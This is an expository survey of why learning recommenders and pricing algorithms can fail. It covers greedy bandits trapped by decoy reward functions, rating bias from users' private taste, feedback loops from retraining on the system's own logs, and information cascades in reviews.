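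Whether a decoy exists depends on the truth as well as the list of candidates. In an example from the paper, the second of two options is worth 1 under both candidates, while the first is worth 2 under one and 0.5 under the other. If the first option is really worth 0.5, a greedy learner that overrates it will try it and discover its true value. If it is really worth 2, the candidate with 0.5 is a decoy, and the learner may stay with the second option forever.

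The main theorem has a positive half and a negative half. Both use a quantity Γ, which measures how far apart the candidates are. For a candidate f, Γ(f) is the smallest nonzero difference between the value f gives to an option and the value another candidate gives to the same option. If the problem is self-identifiable, then after t rounds, T₀ of which supplied the initial data, the greedy learner's expected regret is at most

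$$T_0 + C\left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(r)}\right)^2 \log t$$

for some constant C. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero, whatever the initial data were. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each option, it takes the decoy's recommended option in every later round with probability at least

$$e^{-cK/\Gamma(r_d)^2}$$

for some constant c, and its expected regret is then linear.

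The proof of the positive half shows that the learner can't keep choosing an inferior option b. After enough trials, b's average reward is within Γ(r)/2 of its true value. Any candidate with the wrong value for b is off by at least Γ(r), so it differs from the average by at least Γ(r)/2, and its total squared error grows with every further trial of b. The true candidate's total squared error stays below a multiple of K log t. Once the learner has tried b a constant multiple of K log t/Γ(r)² times, the best-fitting candidate must therefore have the right value for b. Because the problem is self-identifiable, b is not the best option under any candidate that has the right value for b, so the learner stops choosing it.

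The negative half holds because two unlucky events can happen together. The first is that, in the initial data, the single trial of every option other than b gives a result within Γ(r_d)/2 of what the decoy predicts. The second is that b's average always stays within Γ(r_d)/2 of its true value. If both happen, the decoy fits the data better than any other candidate, so the learner keeps choosing b and gets no new data about the other options. The events are independent because they involve different options, and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both happen.

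This lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small. With two options and Γ = 0.1, the exponent is −200 times a constant. The theorem shows that lasting failure is possible, but the bound gives little information about how often it happens. For two options with no known relation between them, the result by Banihashem and colleagues is much more informative.

When greedy learning succeeds, its success owes little to the greedy rule itself. The paper proves that in a self-identifiable problem, regret also stays sublinear for any algorithm that stops choosing an option once the data have established its value and shown that it is inferior. Continuing to choose such an option would yield neither information nor reward.

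The seller stuck at a price of 1.00 breaks even this mild rule. With prices rounded to the cent, the seller's problem is self-identifiable, because the two lines give the same revenue only at 1.00, which is not the best price under either line. A greedy seller that always acted on the better-fitting line would charge 0.78 or 1.33, and sales at either price would eventually show which line was true. The stuck seller averages over both lines and charges 1.00, even though it knows that price is wrong in both cases. So a learner can get stuck without a decoy if it averages over the candidates instead of acting on the best-fitting one.

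If the learner considers infinitely many reward functions, the paper's result leaves a gap between the conditions for success and failure, though this gap can be made arbitrarily narrow. In this case, a stuck learner may also look as if it is still learning, because its estimates can keep changing forever among different reward functions that all recommend the same inferior option.

### Which problems contain decoys

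Structure often protects the learner less than the example of the known sum suggests. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* examines three common assumptions about how the values of different options are related, and finds that almost all reward functions have decoys under each one. The results are for versions of these assumptions in which the values and other quantities lie on a grid.

Under the linear assumption, an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a film scores +1 if it is a comedy and −1 if it isn't, and +1 if it is short and −1 if it is long. The true weights are 0.5 for comedy and 0.2 for shortness, so a short comedy is best, at 0.7, and a long comedy is worth 0.3. Weights of 0.2 and −0.1 are a decoy, because they also give a long comedy 0.3 but rank it first. A service that shows only long comedies learns only that the comedy weight minus the shortness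 weight is 0.3, which is true of both sets of weights, so it can't tell them apart. The paper builds decoys the same way for any number of features, by reversing the sign of the weight closest to zero and adjusting the others.

The Lipschitz assumption is weaker and requires only that similar options have similar values. For almost any inferior option b, some decoy peaks at b, has the correct value there, and falls away on all sides as steeply as the assumption allows.

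Polynomial rewards also have decoys. Suppose viewers' enjoyment depends on a film's length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the true curve is 0.8 − (a − 0.5)², where a is the length. The best length is 0.5. The curve 0.79 − (a − 0.4)² is a decoy because it peaks at 0.4, where both curves equal 0.79. A learner stuck there would lose only 0.01 per round. With a decoy that peaks at 0.2, it would lose 0.09, so knowing that decoys exist is not enough to tell how serious the failure will be.

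Greedy learners can still do well in practice. The paper cites large-scale experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which exploration was necessary in some settings, while greedy learning performed well in others. It also cites theoretical results showing that greedy learning can do well when a very large number of options are nearly optimal, such as when there are more than √T options with values drawn evenly from a range. The learner can then abandon most of the good options by mistake and still have one left. Without exploring, a service with a huge catalogue might therefore find a film that people like, but it wouldn't learn how they rank the rest.

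### When differences between people replace exploration

Recommendations usually go to many different people. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation before it acts, and each option's features can depend on that situation. For instance, the comedy feature could measure how well a film's humour suits a particular viewer.

Suppose the service's best guess is still the decoy, so it recommends long comedies, but for some viewers the comedy feature is 0.9 instead of 1. Their average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, compared with 0.3 for the others. Lowering the comedy feature by 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.05, so the comedy weight must be 0.5 and the shortness weight 0.2. The service can therefore infer that short comedies are better, even though it hasn't shown any.

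The paper's general result is that a linear contextual problem is self-identifiable if each option's features vary in every direction and independently of the other options' features. Then every policy, however bad, produces enough different equations to determine all the weights. The variation can be small, but learning is slower when it is. In earlier work that the paper cites, the features vary randomly with standard deviation σ, and the bound on regret is roughly proportional to √T/σ, so dividing σ by ten makes the bound about ten times as large.

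Varied reactions help only if they give information about the features that matter. Suppose just one film in the catalogue has subtitles, and the service wrongly believes that viewers hate them. Reactions to other films, however varied, will not correct this belief. The paper constructs a decoy of this kind. Even great variety is not enough in the Lipschitz case, because reactions there reveal something only about similar viewers and similar films, so a learner can remain wrong about everything it has not tried.

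For the linear model to help, the same weights must also apply to everyone. The calculation with long comedies attributed the whole difference between the two groups to the comedy feature. If the second group also disliked long films more than the first did, for a reason the features didn't record, the service would learn the wrong weights.

### When the learner sees only acceptances

These theorems about decoys assume that the learner sees the reward of whatever it chose, possibly along with other feedback. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* explicitly excludes problems where the feedback does not include the reward. A film service faces such a problem when it sees only whether people accept its recommendations.

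This makes little difference in the simplest case, where the chance that people accept a film always rises with its latent reward. The film people are most likely to accept is then also the best one, so a service that only needs to find that film can treat an acceptance as a reward of 1 and a refusal as 0. The two-film example still applies, with 0.7 and 0.5 as the chances of acceptance, and the service can still fail permanently in the same way.

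More false accounts can go uncorrected when the service needs to know how much people value the film. In the paper's version for general feedback, a decoy has to correctly predict everything the learner observes after following the decoy's recommendation. If the learner observes only acceptances, the decoy has to predict only the acceptance rate correctly, and it can be wrong about the reward even for the option it recommends.

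Harrison and colleagues' seller also sees only whether each customer buys. Since the seller knows the price, it can work out revenue from this, but not how much customers value the product. At a price of 1.00, half of the customers buy under either demand line. But if the lines continued beyond the range of prices the seller considers, the average buyer would value the product at about 1.28 under steep demand and 1.83 under flat demand. Buyers would therefore gain three times as much from the purchase under flat demand.

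The seller can tell these cases apart by trying other prices, because sales at each price show how many people value the product at more than that amount. A service that charges nothing for individual films cannot do this. Suppose people accept a film with a misleading trailer 70% of the time and a better film 50% of the time. A service that ranks films by acceptance rate will eventually recommend the worse one, even if it never stops exploring both. To avoid this, it needs other evidence of how much people enjoyed each film, or a human model that correctly relates acceptance to reward.

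## Data filtered by recommendations and private taste

Ratings can mislead a service, as clicks can, even though people give them after watching the film. People rate only the films they chose to watch, and they chose those films partly for reasons the service cannot observe. As a result, a service that learns from ratings can rank films in the wrong order even if there is no decoy and it never drops a film.

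### A score plus a private taste

In the model of Schmit and Riquelme, a new user arrives in each round and picks one of K films. Film i has a quality Q_i, the part of its latent reward that all users share. User t also has a private taste θ_it for it, perhaps because she likes the lead actor or a friend recommended it. She knows her taste and the platform never sees it. The platform displays a score s_it for each film, which it calculates from earlier users' ratings. She treats the score as an estimate of quality, picks the film with the highest s_it + θ_it, and then reports the value she got:

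$$V_{it} = Q_i + \theta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here ε_it is zero-mean noise that neither side could have predicted. If every score equalled the film's quality, every user would pick the best film for her, and regret would be zero.

Better personalisation would shrink the private part of taste, but Schmit and Riquelme doubt that it could eliminate this part, because each person uses a service a limited number of times and qualities such as style are hard to record. Evidence from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a University of Minnesota lab, supports their view. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage to guess how they would rate films they had not seen. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), these guesses predicted the members' later ratings better than the platform's personalised predictions. The comparison covers only films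 that members went on to rate, but it suggests that people know things about their own taste that a recommender does not learn from their rating history.

To see how this knowledge distorts ratings, take two films with qualities 0.6 and 0.5. Each user has a taste bonus of 1 for film 1 with probability 0.5 and, independently, the same chance of a bonus of 1 for film 2. Ignore the noise, and suppose film 1 currently has a slightly higher score:

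| User has a taste for | Share of users | Picks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both films | 25% | Film 1 | 1.6 |
| Film 1 only | 25% | Film 1 | 1.6 |
| Film 2 only | 25% | Film 2 | 1.5 |
| Neither film | 25% | Film 1 | 0.6 |

Film 1's ratings average (1.6 + 1.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 1.27, while film 2's average 1.5. The better film gets the lower average because users who care for neither film take whichever is on top, and only enthusiasts pick the other.

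Once film 2's score overtakes film 1's, the lukewarm users move to film 2. New ratings then average about 1.17 for film 2 and 1.6 for film 1, so film 1 eventually regains the lead. If each score is the average of all ratings so far, both scores settle near 1.31, with film 1 ahead in about 69% of rounds. In the other 31%, users who like both films or neither pick film 2 and lose 0.1 each. They make up half of all users, so the average loss is about 0.015 per round, or 15,000 over a million rounds. The loss per round never shrinks, although both films keep receiving ratings, with about 60% going to film 1 and 40% to film 2.

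### Why exploration does not remove the bias

The same reasoning works for K films when each user has a bonus of 1 for each film with probability p. The leading film attracts users who have a taste for it, with probability p, and users who have a taste for nothing, with probability (1 − p)^K. The average bonus among its viewers is therefore p/(p + (1 − p)^K), while everyone who picks another film has a bonus of 1. The best film cannot stay on top if its lead in quality is smaller than this difference in bonuses:

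$$Q_1 - Q_2 < \frac{(1-p)^K}{(1-p)^K + p}$$

Schmit and Riquelme's Proposition 1 states that under this condition regret is linear for any mean-converging score. Such a score depends only on the film's own ratings and the time, and it approaches the plain average of those ratings if the film gets a constant share of the choices.

With two films and p = 0.5, the threshold is one third, well above the gap of 0.1 in the example. The threshold is often higher in large catalogues. With 100 films and p = 1/50, about 13% of users have no favourite and take the leading film, while only 2% have a taste for it. About 87% of its audience is therefore lukewarm, and a film would have to be better than its nearest rival by almost 0.87 to keep its place.

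If the gap is larger than the threshold, the bias can be harmless for some purposes. If film 1 in the two-film example were better by 0.4, it would stay in the lead and every user would choose correctly, but the scores would differ by only about 0.07. A service could use these scores to rank the films, but it would badly underestimate how much better film 1 is.

Standard exploration rules such as UCB1 and Thompson sampling produce mean-converging scores. UCB1 adds a bonus to each option's average rating, and this bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option from the learner's current beliefs, which narrow as ratings accumulate, and acts on those draws. Both rules therefore end up relying on the average rating, which is misleading here.

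The proof covers only tastes that are either present or absent. Schmit and Riquelme acknowledge that one could construct other distributions of taste in which the biases exactly cancel, and that the damage depends on how much tastes vary compared with differences in quality. They therefore simulated 50 films and 5,000 users under four distributions, with 50 runs of each. Plain averages led to linear regret under all four, and unbiased scores did much better.

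### How private taste can help

Private taste also leads users to films that the scores underrate. Suppose the platform could observe Q_i + ε, the quality of the chosen film plus noise, with the user's taste removed. Suppose also that all qualities and scores lie between 0 and 1. A user whose taste for one film exceeds 1, and who has no positive taste for any other, will pick that film whatever the scores are. This is the best choice for her, because no other film could be worth more to her. The platform therefore gets a rating of a film it may have underrated, without anyone having to watch a worse film.

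If a taste exceeds 1 with probability at least γ′ and is zero or negative with probability at least γ, such a user arrives for any given film with probability at least C = γ′γ^(K−1) per round. Schmit and Riquelme's Proposition 2 shows that simple averages of the unbiased feedback are then enough. Apart from constants and terms that don't grow with T, expected regret is at most

$$\frac{K \log T}{\Delta_{\min}^2\, C}$$

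where Δ_min is the smallest difference in quality between two films. When tastes vary smoothly, there is a simple reason for the logarithm. After t rounds the scores are off by roughly 1/√t. Such errors mislead only users who were nearly indifferent, a share of about 1/√t, and cost each of them about 1/√t. The expected loss in round t is therefore about 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T.

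The guarantee is weak for large catalogues. If tastes are symmetric around zero, so that γ is one half, 1/C contains a factor of 2⁴⁹ (more than 500 trillion) for a catalogue of 50 films. Performance in the simulations was much better than this bound suggests.

A greedy service that shows one film at a time gets no such help, because an enthusiast cannot choose a film the service has stopped showing. In Schmit and Riquelme's model, users can see every film and its score, but real users see a limited selection. They call this the most interesting gap in the model. They advise making films with few ratings easy to find, as Netflix does with its "Recently Added" row, instead of designing elaborate exploration strategies.

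### Asking how a film compared with expectations

All of this depends on unbiased feedback. Assigning films at random would provide it, because taste would have no influence on who watches what, but a service cannot make people watch a film. A service could instead correct the averages if it knew the distribution of tastes, but real services do not know it. In the two-film example, a service that knew the distribution would subtract 2/3 from the ratings a film receives while it leads and 1 from the others.

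Schmit and Riquelme therefore suggest changing the question. Instead of asking how good the film was, the service could ask how it compared with what the user expected. In the model she expected s + θ and got Q + θ + ε, so her answer is

$$V - (s + \theta) = Q - s + \varepsilon$$

A user's private taste cancels out of her reported disappointment because it shifts what she expects and what she gets by the same amount. Suppose the service displays a score of 1.3 for a film. An enthusiast expects 2.3 and gets 1.6, while a lukewarm user expects 1.3 and gets 0.6. Both report a disappointment of 0.7. The service subtracts 0.7 from the displayed score and recovers the film's true quality, 0.6.

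The service must add the displayed score back to the answers. Answers to the new question average zero for any correctly scored film, good or bad, so ranking films by the answers alone would favour those people had underestimated. The method also relies on users taking the score at face value. If they mentally reduce a score of 1.3 to 1.0 and report a disappointment of 0.4, the service puts the film's quality at 0.9 instead of 0.6. The method doesn't work with clicks or plays, which involve no question. It also needs numerical answers, whereas most people would say something like "a bit worse than I expected". Seeing a score may also bias the answer towards it. Schmit and Riquelme left testing whether the question works in practice to later experiments.

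*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial that used almost the same question. For 90 days, a large online labour market added one question to the form that clients fill in after a job. About 9,700 of the clients analysed had to compare the freelancer with their expectations, choosing from six answers that ran from "much worse" to "beyond what I could have expected". Scored from 0 to 5, their answers averaged 3.34. Clients who instead gave a number from 0 to 5 averaged 4.59, and 80.6% of their ratings were the maximum. The trial also tested verbal scales that used adjectives or comparisons with other freelancers, and on every verbal scale at most 35.8% of answers were the maximum. The verbal ratings were also better than the numeric ones at predicting whether a client would hire the same freelancer again.

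So people do answer such questions, and they use more of the scale when they do. But the trial was about rating inflation. Garg and Johari assume that clients, or at least those who hire the freelancers, agree on how to rank them. They did not test whether the expectation question removes the effect of private taste.

Services could also ask people to guess their rating of a film before they choose it, as MovieLens did. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) contains these guesses, together with ratings and the recommendations members saw. Asking in advance records what someone expected more reliably than asking afterwards. But the guess combines her opinion of the film's quality with her private taste, so five stars could reflect either. Aridor and colleagues report that the members who answered were not a representative sample, and that the guesses covered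 only a limited part of the catalogue.

### People who watch but do not rate

Schmit and Riquelme's model assumes that everyone who watches a film rates it, but in practice most people don't. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), Hu and colleagues divide self-selection in ratings into acquisition bias and underreporting bias. Acquisition bias concerns who buys the product. Underreporting bias arises because people with moderate experiences are less likely to write a review.

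Statisticians call ratings "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing a rating depends on the rating itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) points out that such data generally do not determine even the average rating. Suppose 40% of viewers rate a film and give it an average of four stars out of five. The other 60% might all have given it one star, or they might all have given it five, so the average among all viewers could be anything from 2.2 to 4.6. Only ratings from people who would not otherwise have rated the film would narrow this range.

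Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) measured the problem in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using 2006 data from Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio service. They asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had given while using the service. Among the 5,400 participants with enough earlier ratings, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. About 1,700 of the new ratings were for songs the participant had already rated, and these agreed well with the earlier ratings. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from which songs people had rated before, not from a change in how they judged them.

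When the researchers asked participants about their rating habits, about 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs that leave them neutral. The difference probably reflects both this selective rating and listeners' ability to steer the service towards music they liked. Predictions for the random songs improved significantly when the researchers added even a simple model of how opinions affect the decision to rate.

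Asking more people for reviews is only a partial remedy. In October 2019 the video game store Steam began prompting players to review a game after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, analysed 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews from just above the three-hour mark as from just below it, and the difference in the share of positive reviews between the two groups grew by 6.6 percentage points. The prompt reduced selection in who writes reviews, because it reached players who would otherwise not have written one. It did not remove selection in who plays, because it reached only those who had picked the game and kept playing for three hours.

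The reviews from above the mark also became less sensitive to change. Before the prompt, 73% of a month's change in reviews by people who had played for under two hours also appeared in reviews from just above three hours. Afterwards only 18% did, while the figure for reviews from just below the mark fell from 81% to 64%. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to scores nearing their maximum, which left little room to move, and partly to prompted reviews reflecting changes in the game less. However, they found no clear loss in the total information the reviews contained, because there were so many more of them. A service that kept interpreting the scores by its old rules would still miss many declines.

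### Recommenders retrained on their own logs

Schmit and Riquelme also simulated how two common methods perform when they train on data that earlier recommendations helped produce. One predicts ratings from known features of each user and film. The other, matrix factorisation, describes each user and film by a few numbers that it infers from the ratings alone.

Both methods made their best recommendations after training on ratings of randomly assigned films. When they trained on ratings from users who had received perfect recommendations, they did little better than a platform that recommended nothing. Subtracting private taste from those ratings helped the feature-based method a good deal but hardly helped matrix factorisation, which still lacked ratings of films that didn't suit people. A system that recommends perfectly can therefore produce poor training data for its successor. Methods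 first trained on random assignments also made worse recommendations after they were retrained on the choices that their own recommendations had led to, especially matrix factorisation.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) adapted the model to users who return many times and whose clicks, not ratings, provide the data. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and six recommendation methods, including recommending at random and recommending by each user's true preferences. Users knew on average 98% of an item's value in advance, but they also favoured items near the top of the list, giving an item in tenth place only about 16% of the weight it would have had in first.

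When the researchers trained each algorithm only once, the choices of users with similar profiles became slightly more alike for a while, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would have produced. When they retrained the algorithms in each of 90 rounds, all the algorithms that learned from behaviour made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have. This effect kept growing without a matching gain in value, and users who got less value from the system tended to be the most affected. Preferences in the simulation never changed, so a learner that took the growing similarity as evidence of shared taste would have been wrong. In a preliminary test, giving more weight to choices that the recommender had made unlikely reduced the similarity and increased the value users received.

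Later simulations start from real consumption records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They simulated two further years of purchases with seven recommenders, most of which they retrained every month. The adoption rate was the chance that each purchase came from a recommended list of 20 items instead of the person's own choice. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one item.

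As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender, meaning that people on average spread their purchases more evenly. For most recommenders, the population's purchases became more concentrated on a few popular items, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%. The overlap between different people's purchases rose by 110% with one recommender and fell by 33% with another. A recommender can therefore make each person's purchases more varied but the population's less varied if it introduces everyone to the same additional items.

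*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by largely the same team, changed this interpretation. It tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening records, again over 24 monthly rounds of retraining. On the Amazon data, moving from no adoption to full adoption raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 with the recommender that concentrated demand most. On Last.fm the collective changes were small. Individual diversity at the end of the two years was again mostly higher with higher adoption. But when the researchers held adoption fixed and followed people month by month, individual diversity fell steadily on both datasets with every recommender. With higher adoption, people started from a more diverse level, but their diversity still declined.

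The recommenders may not have caused this decline. The study reports it for all adoption rates, and its simulated rates include zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation. Even without recommendations, the simulated people draw 40% of the items they consider from their own past purchases and another 40% from generally popular items, which may be enough to narrow their choices. The decline may also come partly from the measure, because the Gini coefficient of a purchase history tends to rise as the history gets longer. Someone who buys her favourite item half the time and something new the other half has a coefficient of 0.17 after four purchases and 0.41 after twenty, although her habits are the same.

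These two simulations also provide little evidence about whether a recommender learns what people want. Their formula for a person's own choices includes the popularity of each item, a measure of how concentrated her past purchases are, and random noise, but no lasting taste for particular items. They can therefore show how a feedback loop redistributes demand, but not how far inferred preferences are from true ones. The simulations by Schmit and Riquelme and by Chaney and colleagues can measure this error because they specify true preferences, but the people in them are invented.

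The effect of such loops on a real service depends on how many choices its recommendations influence. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined 17,512 clicks from six months of a mobile news app's logs. Where the app had logged a list of recommendations for the day, the list contained the clicked article 11.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 9.1% expected from comparable articles available on the same date. Many clicks came through headlines, notifications, search and other parts of the app. The logs do not show whether readers saw the list before clicking, or at all. A recommender that treats clicks as choices from its list will count the unopened articles on that list as rejected, even if the reader never saw them.

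## People who follow the crowd or the displayed prediction

In Schmit and Riquelme's model, users rely on the displayed score when they choose a film but ignore it when they rate one. Real people may be influenced at both points. Someone who doesn't know whether a film is good can infer it from what others chose, and her own choice then reveals little about what she knew or liked. This herding happens even among perfectly rational people. Someone who has just watched the film knows what it is like but may still give a rating close to the displayed score, an effect called anchoring.

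### How a crowd stops learning

Suppose one of two films is better for everyone, and each is equally likely at first to be that one. People choose between them one at a time. Each person has a private tip that points to the better film with probability 0.7, and she sees what everyone before her chose but not their tips. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own tip.

1. The first person follows her tip, so her choice reveals it.
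2. If the second person's tip agrees, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out and she follows her own. Either way, her choice reveals her tip.
3. If the first two both chose film A, the third person knows of two tips for A. Even if her own tip favours B, the evidence is two to one for A. She chooses A whatever her tip, so her choice reveals nothing.
4. The fourth person knows no more than the third did, so she also chooses A, and so does everyone after her.

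Economists call this an information cascade. The idea goes back to two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini, 2020, *Social Learning in non-stationary environments*).

The first two people both choose the better film with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose the worse one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With the remaining probability of 0.42 they split, their tips cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. The probability that the crowd eventually settles on the worse film is therefore

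$$\frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 16\%$$

A cascade usually starts quickly. The probability that none has started after ten people is 0.42⁵, or about 1%. Once one starts, people's choices stop revealing their tips. If the first 101 people had announced their tips instead, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 50,000 times.

A learner that sees a million people in a row choose A should be only 84% confident that A is better, because nearly all the choices reflect the same two tips. If it fitted the softmax rule to these choices, it would infer a very large gap in reward between the films, because the rule assumes that each choice reflects the person's own valuation of them.

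### When someone can overrule the crowd

Better tips make mistakes rarer but don't rule them out. If tips are right 90% of the time, the crowd still settles on the worse film in about 1% of cases. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that whether a wrong herd can last depends on the strongest signal anyone might receive. A tip that is right 70% of the time is a bounded signal, because it multiplies the odds by at most 7/3. Two tips for A put the odds at about 5.4 to 1, which no single tip can reverse. Signals are unbounded if, however confident the crowd is, someone might receive evidence strong enough to overrule it. In that case, a wrong herd cannot last.

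For example, suppose each person gets a score instead of a tip. The scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 if A is better and on −1 if B is better. If earlier choices have put the odds at 1,000 to 1 for A, a person will choose B only if their score is below about −3.45. About one person in 140 gets such a score if B is better, but only about one in 240,000 does if A is better. A single choice of B therefore moves the odds towards B by a factor of about 1,700, and the next person starts out slightly in favour of B.

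This condition is hard for a film service to meet, because a few people must know almost for certain which film is better before watching, and later users must be able to see them choose differently from the crowd.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested how much a crowd's choices depend on chance. They built a website where 14,341 participants, most of them users of a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that they could compare how the same songs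 did in each world.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than in the independent group, whose participants chose without seeing download counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Songs that did well in the independent group did better on average in the worlds too. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

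Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, the songs in the worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. In this second design, people may pick the top song because it is popular or just because it is at the top. A service that ranks by popularity will also find these two influences hard to separate in its own data.

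*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), a study with 12,207 participants, inverted songs' download counts so that the least popular songs looked like the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs tended to regain their popularity.

These results are not a direct test of the cascade model, because participants could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it and so didn't have to infer its quality from the counts. But they could not listen to everything with equal attention, and the counts could affect which songs they tried. Download numbers from a single history, which is all a real service has, therefore give a learner only weak evidence of how much people like each song.

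### What reviews add

Reviews can prevent cascades because reviewers describe how their choices turned out. Someone who watches a film only because everyone else did can still write that it was dull.

In the model that Boursier and colleagues study, customers decide one at a time whether to buy a product of unknown quality. Each knows her own taste and has read all earlier reviews. She buys if she expects the product to be worth more to her than its price, then posts an honest review that reflects the quality, her taste and some noise. Readers know how tastes are distributed and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so they can allow for the fact that mostly enthusiasts bought the product. They learn its true quality under two conditions:

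- Some customers always buy, however low the product's reputation has fallen. Without this condition, a few bad reviews can end all sales for good, just as a greedy learner can abandon a good film.
- At every level of reputation, a good product and a bad one produce different proportions of reviews. Otherwise, even unlimited reviews could not tell them apart.

Under these conditions, belief in the wrong quality shrinks exponentially. With one unknown quality that is either high or low, both equally likely at first, the average belief in the wrong one after t customers is at most

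$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t\,\delta^4}{2\gamma^2 + 4\delta^2}\right)$$

where δ measures how much the proportions of reviews differ between the two qualities, and γ limits how much a single review can change anyone's mind. Suppose everyone buys, and 80% of buyers like a good product while 50% like a bad one. Then δ is 0.6 and γ is about 1.83, and the bound falls below 1% after about 330 customers.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed results on the speed of learning. Koh and Li (2025) report in *Balanced Social Learning* that the 2022 analysis found that learning about a single product always succeeds under its conditions, and that finer review scales always make it faster. To see why a finer scale helps, suppose 50% of a good product's buyers love it, 30% like it and 20% dislike it, while for a bad product the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%. If the site merges "love"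 and "like" into a thumbs-up, 80% of the good product's buyers and 50% of the bad product's buyers give one, as in the previous example. When the product is good, each review then provides less evidence on average, and readers need about 40% more reviews to become equally confident.

What readers can learn from reviews also depends on how much of the past they see. Acemoglu and colleagues, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, distinguish readers who see the full history of reviews from those who see only a summary. Readers with the full history can work out what each earlier buyer believed when she bought, and so what kind of person would have bought at that point. Praise from someone who bought when the product had a terrible reputation is weaker evidence of quality, because only people with a strong taste for it would have bought it then. Readers with only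 a summary cannot make this correction review by review, but they can still learn whether the product is good if the summary behaves differently for good and bad products.

All these results assume that quality is fixed. Boursier and colleagues also let it change with a small probability η per customer. Readers who know this lose, on average, an amount per customer roughly proportional to η ln(2/η), which is small when changes are rare. Readers who think quality is fixed can do much worse. In the thumbs-up example, suppose the product has been good for 1,000 customers and then becomes bad. Readers who think quality is fixed are by then so confident in the product that they need about 870 more reviews, on average, before they think good and bad equally likely. Readers who know that quality can change never become that confident, so they notice the decline much sooner.

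### Learning too fast about one product

Koh and Li show that faster learning can do harm when there are several products and people's tastes differ. In their model, each of two products is worth either 1 or 0 to everyone, and each person also has a taste bonus for each product, which is always less than 1. Each person picks one product, and everyone later learns from what happened.

Suppose the largest bonus is 0.5 and both products are good. An early user of product 1 has an experience that proves it is good. People still think product 2 has only a 40% chance of being good, so nobody expects more than 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 from it, while product 1 gives everyone at least 1. From then on everyone picks product 1, so nobody finds out that product 2 is good too. People who have a bonus of 0.5 for product 2 and none for product 1 each get 0.5 less than product 2 would have given them.

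If everyone had the same taste, this wouldn't matter, because one good product would be enough. Here tastes differ, and a service would see everyone choosing product 1 although many people would prefer product 2 if they knew how good it was. More choices of product 1 would not correct the impression that everyone prefers it.

Koh and Li prove that if everyone can see all past information, any fixed type of evidence leaves some chance of this kind of learning failure. The chance can be made very small if the evidence consists of rare, conclusive failures of bad products. Until a product fails, confidence in it rises only slightly with each use. Neither product gets far ahead, so differences in taste keep both in use and their reputations rise together. This works only if the initial beliefs and the distribution of tastes are balanced enough. Otherwise one product can pull ahead before people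 have learned enough about the other.

### When people see only part of the record

Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2024), in *Social Learning with Limited Attention*, cite a survey in which 76% of customers read between one and nine reviews before buying. They show that if a site puts the newest reviews first, negative reviews stay at the top longer than positive ones, because a negative review discourages the purchases that would produce newer reviews.

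Suppose customers read only the top review, 60% buy after a positive one and 20% after a negative one, and half of all buyers leave a positive review. A positive review then stays on top for an average of 1.7 customers and a negative one for five, so 75% of customers see a negative review, although only half of all reviews are negative. On average 30% of customers buy, compared with 40% if the site showed each of them a randomly chosen review. Beliefs never settle in this model, even as reviews accumulate, because each customer sees only the latest few. A learner might therefore mistake a run of lost sales caused by the order of the reviews for falling demand.

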